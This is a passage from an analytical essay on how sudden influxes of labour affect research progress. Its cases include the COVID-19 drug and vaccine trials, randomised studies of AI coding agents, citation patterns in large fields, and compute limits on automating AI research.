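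By 8 June, 11,303 patients at about 175 hospitals had joined. That is about 140 a day, more than the median trial hoped to recruit in total. Early that month, the researchers announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, and eleven days later that dexamethasone did. Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades. *Dexamethasone in hospitalized patients with covid-19* (2020) gives the overall results for 2,104 patients who were assigned the drug and 4,321 who were not, and the trial's preliminary report divides them by how much help they needed with breathing:

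| Help with breathing | Died within 28 days, usual care | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| Oxygen only | 26.2% | 23.3% |
| None | 14.0% | 17.8% |
| All patients | 25.7% | 22.9% |

The drug helped the sickest patients most and did not help those who could breathe unaided. It may have harmed the latter, though the apparent harm could be due to chance. Across all patients, the difference between the groups was 2.8 percentage points. A trial would need about 3,700 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. With 50 in each, the chance would be about 5 per cent.

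### What coordination changed

The British government helped by choosing which studies came first. According to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, Britain went further than other countries in naming a few urgent priorities, which included RECOVERY, another large trial of treatments and the Oxford vaccine trials. In the United States, Pink Sheet's *Pandemic Clinical Trials Need More Top-Down Control, Gottlieb Says* reported that the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb worried that weak studies were crowding out better ones and held up the British trials as a model. An American programme of shared trials began in April 2020, a month after RECOVERY started recruiting, and its organisers allowed four or five months to launch the first three trials.

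Sharing a control group lets researchers test more drugs with the same number of patients. In the earlier example, nine separate trials of one drug each need 18 groups of 540 patients, or 9,720 in all. A single trial with the same 18 groups can test 17 drugs, because it needs only one group without a drug. However, if that control group did unusually well or badly by chance, it would distort all 17 comparisons.

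Enrolling a larger share of the available patients can help even more. The RECOVERY trial recruited only 10 to 15 per cent of British patients in hospital with COVID-19, and the share at individual hospitals ranged from 3 to 80 per cent. Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, estimated that the dexamethasone result saved 260 lives in Britain in the first month. They calculated that if the trial had recruited half of all eligible patients, the result could have come out on 9 April instead of 16 June and saved about 2,900 lives by mid-July.

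That second figure is too high. In their scenario, the last patients join on 1 April, so nobody could have known by 9 April whether those patients would survive for 28 days. The real trial could report eight days after closing because most of its patients had joined weeks earlier, at the height of the first wave. A result at the end of April would have been more realistic, and by then many of the people it could have helped would already have died or recovered. The broader argument still holds, because raising recruitment from 15 to 50 per cent would more than triple the number of patients, and so the number of questions researchers could answer, without any additional scientists designing trials.

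Other researchers copied the approach. Between January 2020 and May 2021, they registered 58 COVID-19 treatment trials that could add new drugs while they were running, compared with 16 such trials for all diseases between 2001 and 2019. But the typical trial hardly changed. In May 2021, the median randomised trial of the leading candidate drugs still had a planned enrolment of only 140 patients. RECOVERY had enrolled over 48,000 by April 2023. Buccheri and colleagues, some of whom helped to run it, counted 13 results from the trial that had changed medical practice by then.

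### Why the vaccines came so quickly

The vaccines are the best-known success of pandemic research, and they seem to contradict this picture of wasted effort. The fastest vaccine before COVID-19 was the one for mumps, which took about four years in the 1960s. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine took less than eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome:

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
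|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and American government scientists settle their vaccine's design | 2 |
| 16 March | first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech begin their large trials | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | 303 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |

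Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, before most of the 720,801 authors had written about the disease. It could work that quickly because earlier researchers had done the hard thinking. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter RNA so that the body would not attack it. By 2017, researchers working on MERS, a related coronavirus, had found how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to learn. In the research equation, the stock of past results, A, was already high when the labour arrived.

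Public money shortened the next stage. A company normally completes one phase of testing before it pays for the next, and builds up production only once it knows the vaccine works. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech merged the second and third phases, and several companies manufactured doses they might have had to throw away. They could take that risk partly because governments shared it. In July 2020, for instance, the American government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine if regulators authorised it. Ioannidis and colleagues cite an estimate that funders had committed $173 billion to COVID-19 vaccines and treatments by June 2021, and a further $14 billion directly to research.

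The epidemic sped up the large vaccine trials. A vaccine trial cannot end until enough volunteers have caught the disease, and Pfizer and BioNTech had planned their final analysis for 164 cases. They enrolled about 43,500 people and reached 170 cases by mid-November, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as long or ten times as many volunteers. Drug trials were held back by a shortage of patients, but rising infections removed a similar bottleneck for vaccine trials.

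Extra researchers surely helped in places, for example by running trial sites or measuring immune responses, but nobody can separate their contribution from the rest. Money, the number of infections and the willingness to take financial risks all rose together with labour, and the key ideas were older than the disease, so the speed of the vaccines does not measure the effect of added labour. Eleven months instead of four years is a speed-up of about 4.5. If labour had risen tenfold, the labour elasticity would come out as log 4.5 / log 10, or 0.65, which is believable but meaningless because it attributes the whole speed-up to labour.

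## AI coding agents in software development, 2025–2026

Since 2025, software developers have been able to add labour to a project without adding people by using coding agents, AI systems that write and change programs on instruction. Researchers can randomly assign which tasks use these agents, which gives a more direct counterfactual than any of the earlier influxes allowed.

Developers had used simpler AI tools since 2022, mainly autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines of code as they type. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), the first assistant that could act as an agent appeared in 2024, and virtually all the major AI companies released one in the spring of 2025. An agent takes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug that users have reported. It finds and edits the relevant files, runs the program's tests and, if any fail, reads the error messages and tries again. Some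 agents work while the developer watches, and others work alone and hand back a finished change.

Writing code is the first of several steps in producing software. A developer edits lines in files, saves related edits together as a "commit", then opens a "pull request", which proposes adding one or more commits to the main copy of the program. Another developer reviews the proposal and either merges it or asks for changes. Developers periodically publish a numbered release, which people may or may not download and use. Agents can now do much of the work up to the pull request, but people still make most of the decisions about what to build, what to accept and when to release it.

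### From a slowdown to a probable speed-up

Early trials gave conflicting results on whether AI saved time. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). They estimated that engineers with AI features took about 21 per cent less time, with a wide margin of error.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random which ones they could use AI for. The developers had expected AI to cut their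 time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Surveys that ask developers how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools. The ten developers who returned took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both margins of error still included a slowdown of up to 9 per cent. By then many developers would no longer accept a coin toss over whether they could use an agent. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which can't have helped.)

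The experiment therefore left out the tasks on which agents probably saved the most time, and METR thinks its estimates are too low. Random assignment can show what would have happened without the new labour only if people are willing to work without it. METR plans to redesign the study.

### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a whole organisation adopts agents, which timing single tasks can't show. It follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

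Some of that increase might have happened anyway. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and used coworkers' output in the same months to remove changes that affected everyone. This reduced the factor to 1.46, their main estimate. Only about 12 per cent came as an immediate jump, and the rest was associated with accumulated use. That association could reflect reverse causality, because people who get more done for other reasons also accumulate more AI-written code. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect at 14 and 18 per cent, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The evidence that AI increased output is fairly secure, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

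The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers with a public target didn't split their work into smaller pieces, although agents may just write longer code.

He and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for the industry, because nearly all the conditions at this company favoured a large gain. It was young and keen on AI, did not limit spending on commercial tools, and had many new code repositories (where projects keep their code). Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The difference fits METR's first trial, in which the slowdown occurred on mature projects.

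The company's records also show how hard it is to measure how much labour rose. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, counting labour by its cost, as Bloom and colleagues do, makes the agent equal to 6 per cent of an extra person. An output factor of 1.46 would then imply a labour elasticity above 6, which is absurd, so the price of artificial labour is a very poor guide to how many people it replaces.

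### From 17 times the code to 1.3 times the releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happened further along the chain. They combined public records from GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools, and studied more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Contemporaries would have made a poor comparison, since many of them were probably using AI privately. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

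| Step | Autocomplete | Agents the developer supervises | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

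The headline result is that AI raised commits by up to 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Both figures are sums across the three columns. The autocomplete column covers developers who adopted that tool in 2022, and the other two cover developers who adopted theirs in 2025, so no single group recorded a 180 per cent rise.

The percentages are also averages over individual developers, which gives small contributors a lot of weight. Supervised agents raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55 per cent, but the total rises by only 11 per cent. (A footnote in the paper uses the same example but gives 5 per cent, because it divides the average gain by the total.) The effect on GitHub developers' total code output is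 therefore smaller than the table suggests.

Developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Commits showed no lasting gain among subscribers to GitHub Pro and rose 23 per cent among adopters of Docker, which packages programs to run on any machine. Busy periods can therefore explain only a small part of the 109 per cent gain for supervised agents.

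The estimates for releases are less reliable than those for code. They cover only people who had published a release in the weeks before adopting an agent, and they vary by product. Users of Claude Code published 29 per cent more releases, while users of OpenAI's Codex published 0.2 per cent more, with a standard error of about 4 points.

If we measure labour by commits and results by releases, the labour elasticity is log 1.3 / log 2.8, or 0.25. If we measure labour by lines of code instead, it is 0.09. The second figure is probably too low because agents tend to write verbose code, but both are far below the values of about 0.7 that seemed possible for finance and theoretical computer science.

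### Why the gains shrink

Suppose a release takes a team 100 hours: 40 for writing code, 30 for review, and 30 for testing and publishing. If agents make writing code ten times faster, it takes 4 hours and the release takes 64, so the team works about 1.6 times as fast (100/64). Even if writing code took no time, the team would work only about 1.7 times as fast (100/60). Amdahl's law describes this limit, which also applied to the galaxy volunteers.

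After that first improvement, writing code even faster could save the team at most another 4 hours. Halving the review time would save 15 hours and raise the overall factor to 2.04. But in He and colleagues' data, AI-written pull requests spent about 20 per cent longer in review than others of similar size by the same author. Adding 20 per cent to the 30 hours of review would reduce the factor from 1.6 to 1.4.

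Demirer and colleagues describe the same process with a version of the CES formula. At each step, one input is what arrives from the step before, and the other is human effort, which they hold fixed:

gain at this step = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

A is the gain at the previous step and θ (theta) is how strongly this step depends on it. They fitted the two constants to the autocomplete column, because autocomplete helps only with writing, and got θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3. From a 3.28-fold gain in lines, the formula predicts gains of 1.54 times in files (1.51 measured), 1.30 in commits (1.36), 1.19 in pull requests (1.11), 1.13 in projects (1.14) and 1.09 in releases (1.10).

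A ρ of −3 means code is a very poor substitute for the human work that follows it. Even with unlimited lines of code, the formula gives only 1.59 times the files and, to two decimal places, the same 1.09 times the releases. On this estimate, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gains that faster typing could. Supervised agents raised releases by 20 per cent because they also help with later steps, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. However, the estimate is weak evidence because its two constants were fitted to only five numbers, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive.

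The formula also gives a smaller speedup than the worked example, which corresponds to θ = 0.4 and ρ = −1. With ρ at −3, writing code ten times faster would make the team only 1.2 times as fast. One possible reason is that Amdahl's law assumes people can spend the hours they save on the remaining steps, which many developers had not yet started doing. Interviewed by Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommended that companies make teams smaller and shift resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software. If they do, releases could rise further even if the agents don't improve.

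The agents have been improving too, and the two studies differ on how much that mattered. He et al. could not separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience, because both rose together. Demirer et al. followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. The tool's effect on their commits levelled off, then rose sharply in late 2025, when Anthropic released a better model. Autocomplete users, whose model stayed the same, had no such rise. This suggests that better models were the main cause, although the evidence comes largely from a single release.

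### Automating the review

The company in He and colleagues' study has already automated much of its code review. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold over the early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and AI systems reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Human reviews also became less detailed, with written comments on 39 per cent of pull requests before the change and 21 per cent after it.

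Pull requests that received careful human review never moved faster than they had before volume surged. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to decision before the surge, 114 hours at the peak, and about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes to careful human review.

Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as roughly flat, although the share not merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. None of these measures would detect a fault that surfaces a year later, or code that has become too tangled to change safely. If reviewers become more lenient, the merge rate can also hold steady while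 quality falls.

Other organisations have made less use of AI coding agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and found traces of AI in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the period. People continued to review about 80 per cent of pull requests without these traces. The rate for pull requests with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the comparison was weighted by contributor. The number of review comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds.

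Machines will probably take over more of the checks that have a definite answer, such as whether a change breaks an existing test. Judging whether a change is a good idea is harder to automate. A computer can check a formal proof completely because somebody has stated the theorem, but nobody has written down exactly what most programs should do. An AI reviewer may also miss the same kinds of errors as the agent that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model. Companies can remove the human bottleneck at any time by merging code that no person has read, so faster merging does not prove that machines have learned to review code.

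### What releases and downloads measure

The amount of code produced is a poor measure of progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, noted that an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic does not mean eight times the research. Epoch AI instead asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, unaided, to make each contributor's daily changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. For a small but growing share of contributors' days, the estimate exceeded 24 hours. This method accounts for wordy code, but it depends on the models' judgement and still measures effort rather than usefulness.

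Releases are a closer measure of useful output, though they vary greatly in size. A team that publishes monthly will show no gain in releases, even if it puts more into each one. Downloads depend on what people want and whether they hear about it. Demirer and colleagues tracked new programs in four online stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 to 13,000. The number of new apps in Google's store for Android phones recovered modestly after a long decline, and the number of new programs on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, barely changed. Total use of each month's new programs in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores.

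They offer two explanations. The extra programs may be worse, because testing and polishing still take human time, or they may be just as good but compete for a fixed amount of users' attention, as mathematicians competed for readers. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Users may also need more time to find the new software.

People may have found programs better suited to them, and Demirer and colleagues go too far in ruling this out. They cite a fall in the share of new iPhone apps with at least 10 ratings after three months, from about 21 to 14 per cent. But if the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number with at least 10 ratings rose by about a third. Users could have switched to these apps and been better off without using more apps in total.

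Even a perfect measure of app use would leave out software that companies write for themselves. Such software can be useful to the people who asked for it as soon as it is finished, without anyone having to find it in an app store.

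## What the cases share and how well they were measured

No past influx passes all four tests of a clean case. The seven cases contain nine separate episodes, and the table shows how each one does on the tests. M means measured, E estimated and U unknown.

| Episode | Labour | Other inputs | Measure of progress | Pace without the influx | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo, first nine months | equal to 44 full-time people (E); factor for the field U | images fixed (M) | votes (M) | one professional's pace (E) | 15 to 44 for the task (E); field U |
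| Finance, from the 1980s | × 5 (E) | data and computing power rose steeply (M) | how well share prices predict earnings (M) | U | U |
| Theoretical computer science, 1970s | × 2.9 to 8.5 (E) | computers improved, but proofs hardly needed them (E) | lower bounds (M) | pace of the 1960s (E) | 4.6 (E) |
| Soviet mathematicians, 1992–2008 | × 1.04 to 1.06 (E) | posts nearly fixed (M) | papers (M) | projection from Americans' earlier output (E) | 0.98 to 1.04 (E) |
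| Refugee chemists, from 1933 | U | industrial research grew, by how much U | patents (M) | similar fields without émigrés (E) | 1.3 (E) |
| Prime gaps, 2013–14 | U | new theorems (M) | best bound (M) | U | U |
| Prime gaps, 2026 | U | new theorems (M), computing power U | best bound (M) | twelve years without progress (M) | undefined |
| COVID-19, 2020–21 | U | money and data rose (M) | time to a vaccine (M) | the mumps vaccine of the 1960s (E) | 4.5 from all inputs (E); from labour U |
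| Coding agents, 2025–26 | × 2.8, counting commits (E) | reviewers' time fixed (E) | releases (M) | similar developers a year earlier (E) | 1.3 (E) |

Only three of the nine episodes have estimates of both the labour factor and the speed-up. The labour elasticity is between 0.7 and 1.4 for theoretical computer science, between −0.7 and 0.7 for the Soviet mathematicians, and 0.25 for coding agents. These figures are consistent with almost any elasticity a forecaster might have expected beforehand.

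Galaxy Zoo's labour figure is the volunteers' output converted into full-time people, so an elasticity calculated from it would be 1 by definition. The Soviet and coding figures have a milder form of this problem, because they count papers and commits, which are products of labour, rather than hours worked. There may also be no single elasticity to find. Borjas and Doran quote Jones's 2005 remark that economists have little reason to believe the usual form of the research equation is correct.

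Labour is the least reliable column in the table, mainly because head counts are misleading when some people do far more work than others. Lintott and colleagues report that Galaxy Zoo volunteers most commonly cast about 30 votes, which would have taken three minutes at Schawinski's pace. A few cast more than 100,000, which at that pace would have taken about four weeks of full-time work. Authors' contributions to the COVID-19 literature were similarly uneven.

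### What decides how an influx turns out

Progress is fastest at first in fields that have a backlog. *Commons at the Intersection of Peer Production, Citizen Science, and Big Data* (2014) reports that members of Galaxy Zoo called 50,000 galaxies a "Kevin week", after Schawinski's marathon. Fortson and colleagues write that forty hours after the launch, the site was receiving 60,000 votes an hour, more than a Kevin week every hour.

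How long this lasts depends on the size of the backlog and how quickly new work arrives. Suppose a field has a backlog of ten years' work, receives another year's work every year, and increases its staff tenfold. It will clear the backlog in about 1.1 years, and then nine tenths of the staff will have nothing to do. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers met their voting target in four months. Email newsletters sent about a month later still brought a lasting rise in votes, so the project had run short of useful work before it ran short of volunteers.

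A burst can also level off because the problem has a best possible answer, or because a method is close to the best result it can produce. One example is the problem of arranging items in a search tree so that a computer finds them as quickly as possible on average. In 1971, two papers cut the running time of the best exact method from exponential to O(n log n), and Sherry and Thompson found no later exact method that was faster. The bound on prime gaps did not improve for twelve years after Maynard's weights were tuned. Being close to a known limit is therefore a useful sign that a burst may soon level off, although for many problems nobody knows the limit.

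If newcomers need something in fixed supply, such as posts, journal pages or patients, they partly displace other people. This happened in American mathematics but not in industrial chemistry, where companies could create new jobs. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran link the American mathematicians' moves into other fields to diminishing returns, which outweighed the benefits of having skilled colleagues nearby. The small drug trials of 2020 also displaced one another by competing for patients.

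Races for a fixed prize, such as high-speed trading, waste even more labour, because newcomers can succeed without adding anything. One way to recognise such a race in advance is to ask whether a result would still be useful to anyone else if a rival had found it a moment earlier. A theorem or a drug would still be useful, but an arbitrage profit would already be gone.

In the remaining pattern, the bottleneck moves to the next step. This happens when newcomers can do only part of the work, as with volunteers who could classify galaxies but not write papers. AI systems have the same effect when they produce code or proofs faster than people can check them. COVID-19 vaccine development largely avoided this problem because public money and high infection rates also sped up the later steps.

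A single influx can go through several of these patterns. Galaxy Zoo cleared a backlog and then ran short of trained researchers, so a study of its first four months would give a much higher speed-up than a study of its first ten years. Before an influx, one could ask how much unprocessed material the field has, how far it is from any known limit, whether the number of posts can grow, whether a second discoverer adds anything, and whether newcomers can also do the later steps. But these questions come from the same nine episodes that they are used to explain. Their answers would need to predict the outcomes of other influxes before anyone should rely on them.

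### Why measures of the same episode disagree

The measured speed-up usually shrinks as the measure gets further from the newcomers' own work. With AI tools, lines of code rose 17.3-fold but releases only 1.3-fold. In Galaxy Zoo, the team's papers also increased far less than the number of classifications.

Part of the difference is a real loss at each later step. The rest arises because votes, lines of code and manuscripts are close to being counts of labour, so they rise almost automatically when labour does. A useful measure of progress has to be one that could stay flat even when labour increases.

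Measures at the same distance can also disagree, because some count results and others measure their size. Sherry and Thompson count an algorithm as one improvement whether it reduces the number of steps from n^2.9 to n^2.8 or from n² to n log n. For a million items, ignoring constant factors, the first change makes the algorithm 4 times faster and the second makes it 50,000 times faster. Around half of their algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, so an average over all the families mostly reflects the few that improved most.

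The answer also depends on how broadly one defines the field. Borjas and Doran projected that the quarter of American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' would have published 5,062 papers a year in the 1990s. They published 4,015, or 21 per cent fewer. Total output, including the émigrés' papers, was only 2.5 per cent below its projected level.

Expert judgement can differ sharply from such counts. The number of registered COVID-19 trials suggests rapid progress, for example, but officials expected only about 6 per cent of trial arms to give usable results. Most of the other episodes have no comparable judgement, only individual scientists' opinions of individual results.

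People may also behave differently when they know what someone is measuring. Lintott and colleagues found that Galaxy Zoo volunteers became slightly more careful during a test for bias and cast about 3 per cent fewer votes for spirals. The effect was small, but those volunteers had no stake in the result. Developers had a much stronger incentive to change their behaviour at the software company that told them to double their merged pull requests.

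### Which influxes people remember

The reader who suggested Galaxy Zoo, finance and computer science to Davidson was looking for fields that had accelerated. Influxes that achieved nothing are harder to recall, because people rarely write histories of fields that hired many people and progressed no faster.

Suppose five out of ten influxes tripled the pace of progress and the other five had no effect. If historians remember 80 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, their sample will contain, on average, 4 successes and 0.5 failures. The average speed-up in that sample will be about 2.8, although the true average is 2.

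Many influxes also began with a breakthrough, as in finance and the 2013 work on prime gaps, or with a new subject, as in computer science. Politics caused the two migrations, and their speed-ups were about 1 and 1.3, compared with 4.6 for theoretical computer science. Such a gap would be expected if breakthroughs inflate the apparent effect of added people. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the Soviet influx added only a few per cent to American mathematics, while the labour in computer science grew several times over.

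Deaths and dismissals help with this problem, because researchers do not choose to study them for the progress that followed. Borjas and Doran summarise two such studies. Azoulay, Zivin and Wang found that a star scientist's coauthors became much less productive after the star died, but Waldinger found no such loss after the German dismissals. Both studies covered colleagues rather than whole fields, and Azoulay and colleagues wrote that they could think of no experiment that would capture everything a field gains while a star is alive.

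### Large fields in general

Another way to avoid choosing memorable cases is to study every field at once. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. The papers came from Web of Science, a publication database that divides research into 241 subjects. Chu and Evans asked what changes when researchers publish more papers in a subject in a year.

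"Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" reports that as a field grows, citations concentrate on papers that are already famous. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1 per cent received 8.6 per cent of its citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 per cent. The ranking of the 50 most cited papers also changes less from year to year in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next rises from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

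Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too much to read fall back on papers they already know, so authors present their work as an extension of those papers. New ideas also compete with one another, so none gets the sustained attention it needs to spread. Established scholars also cite famous papers more as their field grows, which suggests that a new generation with different habits is not the only cause.

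They also measured how often a paper replaces earlier work instead of building on it. The disruption index is

D = (I − J) / (I + J + K)

I is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, J the number that cite both, and K the number that cite only the references. If 30 later papers cite the paper alone, 10 cite it together with its references, and 60 cite only the references, D is 0.2. Chu and Evans report how the share of disruptive papers falls with the size of the field, and multiplying each share by the number of papers gives the totals:

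| Papers a year | Share with D above 0 | Number | Share among the most disruptive 5% of all papers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

Larger fields produce more disruptive papers in total, but with steeply diminishing returns. A field with a hundred times as many papers has about 7 times as many highly disruptive ones, an elasticity of 0.42 with respect to papers. If we count every paper with D above 0, the elasticity is 0.71. For highly disruptive papers in fields of 10,000 to 100,000 papers, it is only 0.22.

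These compare numbers of papers rather than people, so they are not labour elasticities. Most of the growth was also gradual, which makes it weak evidence about the effects of a sudden influx. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans also raise the possibility of reverse causality. Researchers in a young field may try many approaches until they settle on a fruitful one, which then attracts more people and citations. Chu and Evans found an effect of size beyond the effect of time, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes.

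The more basic objection is that citations measure attention, and a field can advance while its most famous paper stays the same. Chu and Evans themselves note that the most cited article in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982. Yet hardly anyone would call the field stagnant. The article describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample, which biologists need whatever they go on to discover. *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (2023) found that disruptive work receives less attention in large fields, which could mean that scientists there still produce good new ideas but fewer people notice them.

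The disruption index, D, also falls when authors write longer reference lists, even if nothing about the research has changed, because a later paper is then more likely to cite a work's references along with the work itself. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) allowed for this and other biases in 7.8 million articles and found that the trend over time was no larger than noise. This bias casts doubt on the table if papers in large fields have longer reference lists.

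A few extreme scores can also distort averages. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) compares review articles with the papers they cite and shows that removing fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations can change which group looks more disruptive. Chu and Evans used shares, which extreme scores affect less than averages. But if extreme scores were equally common in their data, they could make up nearly half of the most disruptive 5 per cent.

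The findings on concentrated attention do not depend on this index and are more reliable. They suggest that the crowding in American mathematics was not unique to the Soviet influx, but we cannot tell from them how much knowledge a field lost to crowding.

### A better study

To estimate an elasticity, a study based on Davidson's lists of achievements would also need to hide the achievements' dates from the experts judging them, record the inputs for each year, and include comparison fields without an influx. It should choose influxes by size alone, for example by taking every field in which the number of researchers doubled within five years, so that it includes forgotten failures.

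The organisers would rewrite each result in the same style, without names or dates. Experts would then say whether it was more or less important than a fixed benchmark result. Counting the results above the benchmark in each period would give the ratio needed for a speed-up factor. Ranking the results would be less useful, because a ranking doesn't show how much more important one result is than another. If five experts each spent five minutes on each of 500 results, the work would take about 210 hours in total.

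Specialists would recognise many famous results even with the dates hidden. The study could ask them to guess each date, then check whether they gave higher ratings to results they could date correctly. Older results have also had longer to prove useful, so the specialists should consider only what each result led to within, say, twenty years.

The lists would have to be long to measure the speed-up precisely. Suppose the experts find 20 important results in the decade before an influx and 40 in the decade after. The pace seems to have doubled, but allowing for chance, the speed-up could be from about 1.2 to 3.4 times. If labour rose fivefold, the elasticity could then be from 0.1 to 0.76. Estimating the speed-up to within about 20 per cent would take some 170 results before the influx and 350 after it.

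Comparing a field with its neighbour can mislead because people move between fields. If a field's pace triples while its neighbour's stays constant, the speed-up appears to be 3. But if the neighbour would have become 1.5 times faster had it not lost people to the growing field, the correct figure is 3/1.5, or 2. The best comparison is a field that uses similar methods but that few of the newcomers came from or could have joined instead.

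The influx of Soviet mathematicians was too small to make a good test, although the case already has a good comparison group and mainly lacks a better measure of progress than papers. Even in the ten most Soviet fields, émigrés wrote only about 12 per cent of American papers. If that reflects their share of the labour, and the added labour had its full effect, reliably detecting the gain would take nearly a thousand important results in each period.

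Theoretical computer science would be the most useful case to study further. Its labour grew several times over, its results can be traced to dates and authors, and faster computers can explain little of its progress. Sherry and Thompson's 163 improvements average only about 20 a decade, but the field's conferences and journals could supply hundreds more. Number theory could serve as a comparison field if few of its researchers moved into computing. The test could be repeated on the second wave of doctorates, from 1982 to 1995, when the subject was no longer new.

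Such a study still could not fully separate the effect of the people from the effect of the new subject, because the first wave had easier problems to solve than the second. It also could not show what happens when another input runs short, because theorists need little besides time to think.

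## What carries over to AI systems doing AI research

Theorists need little besides time to think, but most AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. An influx of AI labour would therefore run short of compute, as the COVID-19 drug trials ran short of patients. The influx would also be far larger than any on record.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's compute could supply the labour of about 20 million researchers, with a tenfold error possible in either direction. OpenAI has enough compute for running models to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In tests on research tasks, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million. For a company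 with 4,000 researchers, that would be 5,000 times the labour. By comparison, labour in theoretical computer science rose at most about 8.5-fold in the 1970s.

The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that no compute is used to serve customers. If only a tenth of the compute went to research, labour would still rise 500-fold. Computing power grows much more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a 5,000-fold rise would take seven years.

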